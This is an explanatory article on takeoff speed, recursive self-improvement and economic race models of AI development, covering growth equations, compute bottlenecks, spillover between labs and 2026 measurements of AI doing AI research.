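# Takeoff speed and recursive self-improvement in models of AI races

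## What are takeoff speed, recursive self-improvement and race models?

Race models come from economics and game theory. They describe rivals, usually companies or states, that develop the same technology at the same time. Each rival chooses how fast to go and how much care to take, and its outcome also depends on what the others choose. Over the past decade researchers have applied such models to advanced artificial intelligence, where the results depend heavily on how quickly AI would improve once it could do the work of the people who build it. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far surpassing them, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those systems then do the research better.

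### From Good to Bostrom

The British mathematician I. J. Good put the idea into print in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He meant a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the argument depends on a step Good left implicit, in which the first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at building its successor.

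Good's passage gives no duration. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied some in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he asked how long the step from human-level AI to radically superhuman AI would take. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom treated the rate of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

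Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, explains that effort rises around human level because success attracts money and talent. It rises faster after the "crossover", when the system starts doing most of the work of improving itself. If the difficulty falls or holds steady, the ratio of effort to difficulty rises, and Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. *Superintelligence 6* disputes this argument and describes its most controversial step as the premise that either progress explodes before crossover or crossover lies close to human level.

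In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a rival definition based on economic growth. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would be very fast by historical standards. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, presents both definitions and notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

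The two measures can also diverge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes how quickly capabilities improve from how quickly they spread through the economy. AI could improve enormously inside a laboratory before anyone deploys it. Capability is the better measure for studying races, since a company can be far ahead of its rivals while national output has hardly moved.

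In a 2023 report, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the length of takeoff rather than using the labels. He estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman systems would follow within a year. The blog Astral Codex Ten uses the report to explain why the term "slow takeoff" misleads people. "Slow" here means gradual, with AI speeding up research more as it becomes more useful. Because the early help brings every later milestone forward, AI is further along at every date during a gradual takeoff than it would be in a sudden one.

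Sarma and colleagues describe a gradual camp on takeoff speed, which expects years of visible and continuous improvement, and a rapid camp, which expects automated research to compress years of progress into months or weeks. Others expect persistent bottlenecks, so superintelligence could come a decade or more after fully automated research.

### Help, automation and acceleration

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean several different things. Ord applies the phrase whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether the feedback dies out or explodes. Other writers reserve it for full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) think the phrase plausibly originated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2001. They use narrower terms because they find its uses so inconsistent.

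AI that merely helps with research is at the weak end of the range. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 percent faster to use. If its staff spend about 0.5 percent of their working time searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of its labour and its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast, which is real feedback but far too weak to matter.

Full automation refers to AI's ability to do the work. Cunningham and colleagues call research "automatable" when AI can autonomously make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. A laboratory could reach that point and still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption.

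Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems). Good treated automation as enough for this. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve, or the feedback may be limited by a bottleneck such as a shortage of compute for experiments. In either case, a fully automated laboratory would speed up for a while and then slow down again. Their rough calibration, from September 2026, suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening. The capability level at which it becomes strong enough is called the self-improvement threshold, and it may not coincide with full automation.

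### The parts of a race model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces today's models of AI races to models that economists built in the late 1970s and 1980s to study firms competing for patents. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a static model of AI races, in which each team decides once how much safety to trade for speed. In their model, a more valuable first place weakens the incentive for safety. In later, dynamic models, rivals choose repeatedly during the race.

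Any such model must specify who the rivals are, what they can choose, what changes as they choose, and what they get at the end. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), for example, two teams must complete W development rounds, playing safe or unsafe in each. Safe play subtracts c from a team's payoff and moves it forward at speed 1, while unsafe play subtracts nothing and moves it at a higher speed, s. The teams share a benefit, b, in proportion to their speeds. Other models let rivals choose any speed or stop altogether. Many also track more than one changing quantity, such as each rival's capability and the state of safety knowledge.

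A race with a single round is simple enough to solve by hand. Let the benefit be 12 and the cost of safety 1, and suppose a reckless team moves twice as fast as a careful one but has a 25 percent chance of a disaster that wipes out its own share and leaves its rival unharmed. Two careful teams each get half the benefit minus the cost of safety, or 5. If only one team is careful, it gets a third of the benefit minus the cost, or 3, while the other expects three quarters of 8, or 6. Two reckless teams each expect three quarters of 6, or 4.5.

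| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A: 5, B: 5 | A: 3, B: 6 |
| **A cuts corners** | A: 6, B: 3 | A: 4.5, B: 4.5 |

In an equilibrium, no rival can gain by changing only its own choice. The only equilibrium in this table is for both to cut corners. If B is careful, A gets 6 by cutting corners and 5 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A gets 4.5 by doing the same and 3 by being careful. A therefore does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Yet both would prefer the outcome of both being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

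The pattern depends on how large the danger is. At a 40 percent chance of disaster, a team that cuts corners against a careful rival expects 4.8, less than the 5 it gets by also being careful. But a team facing a reckless rival still does better by being reckless, with 3.6 against 3. There are now two equilibria, one safe and one unsafe, and which one the teams reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Above 50 percent, care is the better choice whatever the rival does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns readers to look only at the order of the numbers in its payoff table, and much of its case against racing concerns that order. It argues that racing raises the risks and makes opponents more likely to race, so racing is not in a rival's own interest.

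It also matters whom the disaster hits. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an early model of this type, disaster hits only the unsafe player, as in the table. Suppose instead that any disaster ruins both teams, and that each reckless team independently has a 60 percent chance of causing one. A careful team with a reckless rival still faces a 60 percent chance of ruin and bears the cost of safety either way, so it expects 0.6, while being reckless too would bring 0.96. Mutual recklessness is therefore an equilibrium again, even though the same level of danger made care the obvious choice when each team bore only its own risk.

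Models that run through time express danger as a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance of reaching time T without a catastrophe is e^(−hT). Rivals also value later gains less than earlier ones, at a discount rate r, and this shrinks a prize by the factor e^(−rT). A prize V that arrives at time T is therefore worth

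V × e^(−(r + h)T)

A prize of 100 that a careful laboratory would reach in two years is worth about 74 today, at a discount rate of 5 percent a year and a hazard rate of 10 percent a year. If cutting corners brings the prize forward by a year, it is worthwhile as long as the hazard rate stays below 25 percent a year. If a rival also has a 30 percent yearly rate of arriving first, and the loser gets nothing, that rate enters the exponent just as the hazard does. The laboratory would then accept a hazard rate of up to 55 percent a year to save a year. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates influences of this kind for a calibrated takeoff. It distinguishes discounting, the contest for the prize, and the "hazard externality", which is the danger that one rival's speed imposes on everybody else and that the rival has no selfish reason to consider.

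In a dynamic model, each rival chooses a rule, such as "match whatever the other did last", and in equilibrium the rivals' rules are best replies to one another. Rules let behaviour depend on who is ahead, which a single payoff table cannot show. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) seem to have followed such rules. They played in pairs, repeatedly choosing safe or unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development was faster and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it built up a private risk, capped at 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The paper attributes unsafe play to early momentum, the opponent's conduct and fear of falling behind, and not to risk preferences alone. Participants in a stylised game differ greatly from a company's board, but both could fear falling behind.

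### Lead time and capability gap

"Ahead" has two meanings in a race. Lead time is how many months the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. The capability gap is how much more capable the leader's systems are than the follower's at the same date. A given lead time corresponds to the same capability gap only while the pace of progress is constant.

Suppose capability means the amount of research work a system does in a day, and it doubles every twelve months for two companies, one of which is six months behind the other. The leader's systems then do about 1.4 times as much work as the follower's. If capability instead doubles every three months and the follower stays six months behind, the leader's systems do four times as much work, because six months now contains two doublings. The same lead in time then produces a larger gap in capability. Conversely, if the leader's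 systems still do only 1.4 times as much work when capability doubles every three months, the follower is only six weeks behind.

Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would make a winner-take-all dynamic more likely, because it would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. The size of that gap depends on how capability is defined in the model, and Ord calls it "remarkably unclear" whether that variable should represent intelligence itself or the computational efficiency with which a system delivers it.

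### Where takeoff enters a race model

Assumptions about takeoff enter a race model in five places. The most direct is the growth curve, the rule that turns effort into capability. It may be a steady exponential, a curve that steepens as AI takes over the research, or a jump at a threshold. The curve also determines how much capability a month's lead provides, so it affects the payoff. A modeller can give everything to whoever arrives first, however small the margin (a winner-take-all payoff), or let the payoff rise smoothly with the size of the lead, so that the runner-up also gets something. Faster takeoff makes a winner-take-all payoff more plausible, especially if the gap could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals.

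Takeoff speed also determines how many rounds the game has. Rivals that can review each other's conduct once a month get sixty chances to respond during a five-year takeoff and two during a two-month one. With only two rounds, threats and promises that would work in the longer game may have no effect.

A faster takeoff can increase or decrease the total danger. State hazard comes from having systems of a given capability and accrues with time, while step hazard comes from advancing to stronger systems and accrues with progress. Halving the length of a takeoff halves the exposure to a constant state hazard, but it doesn't reduce the step hazard and may increase it, because safety researchers have less time to prepare for each step.

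Finally, the race depends on what the rivals believe. They may not know where the self-improvement threshold lies or how close a competitor is to it, and they may disagree about how fast AI will advance after that point. Sarma and colleagues point out that the acceleration could happen inside laboratories, where outsiders see little until a company deploys its systems. In a 2026 model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two firms choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold while both face the same risk of disaster. Low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out. Keeping to a slower pace becomes harder when the firms can hide their capabilities from each other.

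## When does AI research done by AI become a compounding advantage?

The self-improvement threshold depends on two opposing effects. Better software gives a developer more AI researchers to work with, but each further improvement is harder to find than the one before. The economist Charles Jones combined these effects in a 1995 model of technological growth, and much of the recent work on AI, including Ord's, starts from his equation:

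growth rate of S = d × L^a × S^(−b)

Here S is software efficiency, the amount of AI work a developer gets out of each chip. L is the amount of research labour and d is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent a measures returns to more labour. It is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. At a = 0.5, doubling the staff raises the pace of progress by 41 percent. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At b = 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the pace by 29 percent if the staff stays the same size.

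While humans do the research, L does not depend on S, and progress slows unless the company keeps hiring. Once AI does all the research, the labour supply is the compute devoted to it, C, multiplied by the work each chip yields. So L = C × S, and the equation becomes

growth rate of S = c × S^(a − b), where c = d × C^a

Doubling software efficiency now doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the pace by 2^a, but ideas also become harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^b. Growth accelerates only if a exceeds b. In the table, a is 0.5 and S starts at a growth rate that would double it in a year if the rate stayed constant.

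| | First doubling of S | Tenth doubling of S | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b = 0.75 (a below b)** | 13 months | 62 months | 27 years |
| **b = 0.5 (a equal to b)** | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| **b = 0.25 (a above b)** | 11 months | 2 months | 4.8 years |

When b is 0.75, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. When a and b are equal, growth is exponential, and any small change in either exponent would make it faster or slower than exponential. When b is 0.25, S becomes infinite in the equation after about 5.8 years. The three cases look almost the same during the first year, so a developer watching its own progress could not easily tell which one it was in.

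Infinite efficiency is a product of the mathematics, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it. In the equation, every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, a developer first has to design, train and test a new system, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He illustrates why it matters with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, speed becomes infinite after four years. If a generation always takes at least, say, three months, speed never becomes infinite. Growth may still be faster than exponential for a while, but Ord thinks it plausible that growth would then settle into a steady, very rapid exponential and finally level off.

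S measures how much AI labour a chip provides, but not how intelligent that labour is. Ord therefore calls the process a "labour explosion" and considers the model something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research that raises its intelligence.

### When compute cannot be replaced

Research also requires experiments, which run on chips. Suppose that research effort combines AI labour with experimental compute, E, and that labour has a weight s between 0 and 1:

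effort = (C × S)^s × E^(1 − s)

Only the labour part grows when software improves, so the exponent in the growth equation falls from a − b to s × a − b. In the accelerating case above, where a is 0.5 and b is 0.25, growth accelerates only if s is greater than 0.5. If s is 0.4, the exponent is −0.05 and progress gradually slows, even though the AI researchers have not changed.

This formula still lets a developer make up for scarce chips with extra labour. A stricter version sets effort equal to whichever input is scarcer. The loop then runs at full strength until the AI researchers can propose more experiments than the chips can run. After that, extra labour adds nothing and the pace falls in proportion to S^(−b), whatever the value of a.

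It is unclear from the evidence which version is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues discuss an attempt to estimate how far labour can substitute for experimental compute, which they describe as inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10 percent on final training runs. But a much larger supply of careful AI researchers might need fewer experiments. More efficient software could also let the same chips run more experiments, which would restore part of the feedback loop.

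Training compute can also be a bottleneck, because some algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the level of algorithmic progress, S. If T is 10, raising S from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising S further to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips.

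A loop can also stall because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training a model has two steps that use equal compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing. Overall efficiency roughly doubles and then stops rising. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and expect AI to cause some, since it is very likely to be better at improving some parts of training than others.

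### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues express these effects as elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1 percent. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Here S is algorithmic efficiency, and the return to research is a/b. In the simple loop, 1 percent more efficiency gives 1 percent more research labour, so the other two terms multiply to 1 and the condition is again a > b. When experiments also need compute that labour can only partly replace, those two terms multiply to s, and the condition becomes s × a > b.

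One estimate of the return to research compares growth rates. If progress is steady while research inputs grow, the extra inputs must be just offsetting the growing difficulty, so the return, a/b, equals the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of inputs. Assuming both have tripled each year, the return is 1. The response of capability is estimated at 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. For the advantage to compound, the response of research effort must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional index point must raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

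Cunningham and colleagues looked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to estimate how close developers are. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. That works out to a gain of about 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also believe the gain per point is rising.

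The result is sensitive to its inputs. The paper also cites a 2026 estimate that efficiency across the whole development process grows tenfold a year. With that figure, and inputs still tripling, the return to research is about 2.1 and the required gain falls to roughly 7 percent a point, which a 9 percent gain would exceed. But a survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 percent a point over the same range, which would fall short. OpenAI has also reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, so research inputs may now be growing much faster than the calibration assumes, which would raise the required gain.

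Two of the authors acknowledge this in a note on the website of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI systems. They call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. METR published the note as an unpolished update that may not reflect METR's view.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not decide a race. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad ones that matter to the wider economy. The acceleration needs only the narrow kind. They consider it more likely in work that a computer can check easily, such as programming and mathematics, so a developer could pull far ahead there and gain much less in fields where results are harder to check. If the prize in a race model is military or economic dominance, the model has to include the step from narrow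 to broad capabilities.

### Loops that run through several developers

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by a different route and extends it to several developers. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number, familiar from epidemics, where it counts the new infections that each case causes. In his model an improvement in AI raises research productivity, and this leads to further improvement one development cycle later. The reproduction number is

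closure × recursive gain / frontier hardening

Recursive gain is how much one more unit of capability would raise later research productivity if nothing were lost. Closure is the share of this gain that survives testing, integration and training and reaches the next system. Frontier hardening is how quickly progress gets harder. If closure is 1, the gain corresponds to a and the hardening to b, so the number is a/b. When the number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from cycle to cycle, and when it is below 1, they fade.

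With a gain of 3, a hardening of 2 and a closure of one half, meaning that half of the gain gets through, the reproduction number is 0.75. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, closure then rises as AI improves, and the number climbs to just under 1.1. Because progress is getting harder, the number soon falls back below 1, well before the system reaches his marker for human-level AI. The brief period above 1 still cuts the time to that marker from 24 years to 13, and the time from there to superintelligence from 72 years to 12. Burtsev presents these figures as illustrations, not forecasts, since nobody has measured the gain, the closure or the hardening.

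In this model, more spending speeds up progress but also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the reproduction number stays about the same and the company gets little closer to the threshold. A company can therefore advance very quickly without being in a self-amplifying loop, or be in one before anybody notices. The delay before an improvement feeds back into research also limits the speed of amplification, as generation time does for Ord. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the extra progress an improvement causes cannot double faster than about every ten months, whatever the budget.

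Progress also reaches rivals through publication, leaks, theft, hiring or copying, which economists call spillover. Burtsev finds that spillover can make a group of developers self-amplifying even when none of them is self-amplifying alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each improvement in one also produces 0.4 of an improvement in the other. If both improve by one unit, each gets 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from its rival's in the next cycle, for a total of 1.1, so the gains grow. The transfer has to run in both directions. If one laboratory learns from the other and gives nothing back, the combined number remains 0.7.

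A company that measured only its own loop could then conclude that it was safely below the threshold while the industry was above it. The benefits would also be shared, so the acceleration would not by itself put anyone ahead. In Burtsev's simulations, three open developers with strong exchange and 20 percent less research effort go from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Three closed laboratories, the strongest of which starts exactly at the threshold on its own, take 6.1 years. The closed laboratories' capabilities gradually diverge because each keeps most of its gains.

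### Two rivals with unequal compute

Suppose two companies have both automated their research, neither learns anything from the other's work, and one has twice the compute of the other. They start with equally good software, and a and b are both 0.5. In Ord's version of the equation, the growth rate is proportional to C^a, where C is compute, so the growth rate of the company with less compute is 0.5^0.5, or about 71 percent, of the other's.

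If the stronger company's software doubles in efficiency every year, the weaker company's doubles every 17 months. After five years the first has improved 32-fold and the second about 12-fold, so the stronger company's software is 2.8 times as efficient. The stronger company also has twice the chips, so it can run 5.5 times as many AI researchers. After ten years its software is 7.6 times as efficient as the weaker company's, even though it still has only twice the chips.

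The gap depends heavily on b. After four years, the stronger company's software is 2.3 times as efficient if b is 0.5 and 7.6 times as efficient if b is 0.25, because its better software now speeds up its research as well. If b is 0.75, it is only 1.7 times as efficient, and the ratio can never exceed four. The company ahead runs into harder problems sooner, which gradually cancels the advantage of its extra chips. The software gap therefore grows without limit only if a is at least as large as b.

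A compute bottleneck doesn't help the weaker company catch up. If it has half as many chips for both experiments and AI labour, its research effort is half as large at equal software, and it again grows 71 percent as fast. The bottleneck weakens the feedback for both companies but leaves the compute advantage intact. Lower returns to labour narrow the difference in growth rates. At a = 0.2, the weaker company would grow 87 percent as fast, but a value that low would also make acceleration less likely.

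The calculation holds compute fixed, which probably understates the leader's advantage. Cunningham and colleagues describe a slower loop in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips, and they consider it self-evident that this already happens at individual companies. Spillover reduces the leader's advantage, because a follower that can copy part of each advance does not have to rediscover that part.

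### How much AI research AI did in 2026

The exponents a and b come from data that only AI developers have, and some developers began to publish related figures in 2026. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Its engineers were adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff in March, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, and the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

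Faster coding does not speed up research to the same extent. If AI does 80 percent of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job goes only five times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company.

Anthropic's tests of research ability also show large gains under limited conditions. In one test, Claude had to speed up the code that trains a small model. Its average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and does not translate into faster training of real models. In a more open task, on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, two researchers closed 23 percent of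 a performance gap in a week. Claude agents closed 97 percent, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

The evidence is weaker that AI can choose what to work on, the skill that matters most for full automation. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done. A separate copy of Claude judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental and does not depend on rare insight, so the loop could strengthen even if AI never acquires good judgement.

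In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index rates research tasks on Epoch AI's scale, from no AI involvement (level 0) to fully autonomous work (level 5). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines level 3 as AI that "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction, and level 4 as AI that "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*.

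Anthropic compiled the index from its own records, including staff messages. The index measures how people and AI divide the work, not how much faster the work goes. A task that Claude leads may take as long as before if its experiments have to wait for chips.

OpenAI said on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. In the model's terms, it measures the quantity of AI labour but not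 its value relative to human labour.

None of these figures can be put directly into the acceleration condition. Cunningham and colleagues say they most need data from developers on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside laboratories, how research spending is divided between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Ord suggests that governments might require laboratories to report their generation times. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor measures such as the index.

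## Does a lead grow or shrink as progress accelerates?

People who expect one company or country to dominate AI often argue that a lead widens as AI progress accelerates. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes this view as part of a "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI systems do the research, the developer with the best systems progresses fastest, so its lead can only widen, and even a small lead becomes insurmountable. The growth equation for automated research supports this argument only in part. Under some conditions it predicts a widening gap in capability, but the lead measured in months follows a different pattern, and copying or a limit on capability can stop the gap from widening.

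### Two rivals on the same curve

Suppose two companies have both automated their research, have the same fixed amount of compute and learn nothing from each other. If one starts three months behind, it repeats the leader's progress with a three-month delay, so the lead time stays constant. The capability gap widens if progress is accelerating and narrows if progress is slowing.

If a, the returns to research labour, equals b, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, growth is exponential and the ratio of the two companies' capabilities stays constant. If software efficiency doubles every year, a three-month lead makes the leader's software 1.19 times as efficient as its rival's, both today and in ten years. If b is larger than a, growth slows and the ratio falls towards 1. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.75, the ratio for a three-month lead falls from 1.19 to about 1.07 over ten years.

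If a is larger than b, call the excess k. The growth equation is then

growth rate of S = c × S^k

and its solution is that S is proportional to 1 / R^(1/k). Here R is the time left until the blow-up date, when S becomes infinite in the equation. The follower is on the same curve but has R + lag left, so

leader's S / follower's S = ((R + lag) / R)^(1/k)

The lag stays the same while R shrinks, so the ratio grows without limit. The arithmetic is easiest with k = 1, an extreme case in which researchers never duplicate each other's work and ideas never get harder to find. With a three-month lag, a leader with twelve months left is 1.25 times as capable as the follower. The ratio rises to 2 with three months left and 7 with two weeks left.

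Weaker feedback delays this widening. At k = 0.25, a leader growing at the same rate today would have 48 months left instead of 12, and the ratio would be 1.27. Three years later, with 12 months left, the ratio would be 2.4.

### What a ceiling does

No real system becomes infinitely efficient, so the lead must eventually stop widening. In the earlier example with k = 1, if the leader has a capability of 1 twelve months before the blow-up date and no system can exceed 24, the leader reaches that limit two weeks before the date.

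| | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **12 months before the blow-up date** | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| **3 months before** | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **2 weeks before (leader reaches the ceiling)** | 24 | 3.4 | 7 |
| **1 month after the leader reaches it** | 24 | 4.8 | 5 |
| **2 months after** | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| **3 months after** | 24 | 24 | 1 |

The follower catches up three months after the leader reaches the ceiling, because it was always three months behind. The leader is at least twice as capable for a total of about five months. Whether this gives the leader a lasting advantage depends on what it can do in that time.

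In Burtsev's model, self-amplification always ends before capability reaches the frontier of the current research paradigm, but a new architecture or training method can move that frontier outwards and restart the process. The gap between rivals could therefore open and close several times. If both had already stalled under the old paradigm when a breakthrough came, the earlier lead would no longer matter, and whoever found the breakthrough would start the next round ahead.

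### More compute for everyone, or for one side

In the example, compute is fixed, but in practice it grows. If both companies' compute grows equally, the follower has more chips when it reaches a given level than the leader had at that level, so it makes the same progress in less time. If the extra chips alone double the pace of research every year, a three-month lead shrinks to about seven weeks after one year. The leader's advantage in software is no smaller, because when it reaches any given level, the ratio between the two companies' software levels is the same as it would be with fixed compute. The leader also reaches that level sooner.

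Unequal compute also changes the lead time. A leader with more chips extends its lead in both months and capability. A follower with more chips can catch up, but the longer it waits, the more chips it needs. To reach the blow-up date at the same time as the leader, the follower's research has to run (R + lag) / R times as fast as the leader's would with equal software, where R is the time the leader has left. With a three-month lag, the follower's research has to run 25 percent faster if the leader has twelve months left, twice as fast if it has three months, and seven times as fast if it has two weeks. At a = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the compute, and a sevenfold pace takes 49 times. If growth is of this kind, a country that plans to outbuild a rival's data centres has to do so early.

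### Why a month's delay protects less and less

The example also assumes that there is no spillover, which is its least realistic feature. If the follower can instead copy everything the leader does with a one-month delay, the formula still applies, with one month as the lag. At k = 1 the leader is 1.08 times as capable with twelve months left, 1.33 times with three months left and 3 times with two weeks left. Copying helps the follower at every date, but a month's delay covers far more progress near the end than it did a year earlier.

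To hold the ratio at 1.25, the follower would have to copy faster and faster. Its delay could be three months at the start, but only about three weeks when the leader has three months left, and less than four days when the leader has two weeks left. The time needed to hire an engineer or build a copied system does not shrink automatically as research speeds up. AI could shorten some of these steps, since a capable system could help its owner reproduce a rival's method from a few hints.

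The economist Li Gan treats spillover differently. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that the follower closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month, in addition to what its own research adds. A wide gap therefore pulls the follower forward harder than a narrow one. If both sides move at constant speeds, the gap settles at

(leader's pace − pace of the follower's own research) / share copied per month

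Suppose the leader gains 3 points of capability a month, the follower's own research adds 1, and the follower copies 10 percent of the gap each month. The gap settles at 20 points, or just under seven months of the leader's progress. If the leader speeds up to 6 points a month and the follower's own research doesn't speed up, the gap settles at 50 points, or a little over eight months. However fast the leader goes, the follower never trails by more than ten months, which is 1 divided by the share of the gap it copies each month. Once the leader is fast, Gan's rule therefore works much like a constant delay. Further acceleration adds little to the follower's lag in months but keeps widening the gap in capability.

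Copying has another limit, since the follower can only copy what the leader has already done. In Gan's model, a follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. Catching up also takes longer than the lead suggests, even if the leader stops completely. A follower that is 30 points behind and gains 5 points a month, 1 from its own research and 4 from copying, is six months behind at that rate. If the leader halts, the follower closes about 21 points in the first six months, but copying slows as the gap shrinks, so the last 9 points take another six months.

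Gan's calibration reproduces this pattern, with a six-month lag that takes twelve months to close and 81 percent of the follower's initial progress coming from copying. Nobody has measured that share, which Gan infers from a lag and a catch-up time that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed as judgements for a scenario. The result also depends strongly on the follower's compute. With the same six-month lag but as much compute as the leader, the follower catches a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of twelve.

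### How far the followers trail in 2026

Some public evidence on the size of the lag comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to run. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Epoch AI that these models trailed the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the lag on prominent benchmarks at less than a year and noted that it had narrowed since January 2025. In October 2026, *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) gave six months to a year as the common rule of thumb and found that open and closed models were improving at similar rates.

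How far open models lag behind closed ones varies with the kind of work. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) notes that open models already match closed ones on several economically valuable tasks at a small fraction of the cost, and finds no tendency for the closed frontier to pull away. According to the *Blueprint*, theoretical physicists still find open models qualitatively less useful for their research. If research ability drives further progress, the physicists' experience may be the better guide to a self-improvement race.

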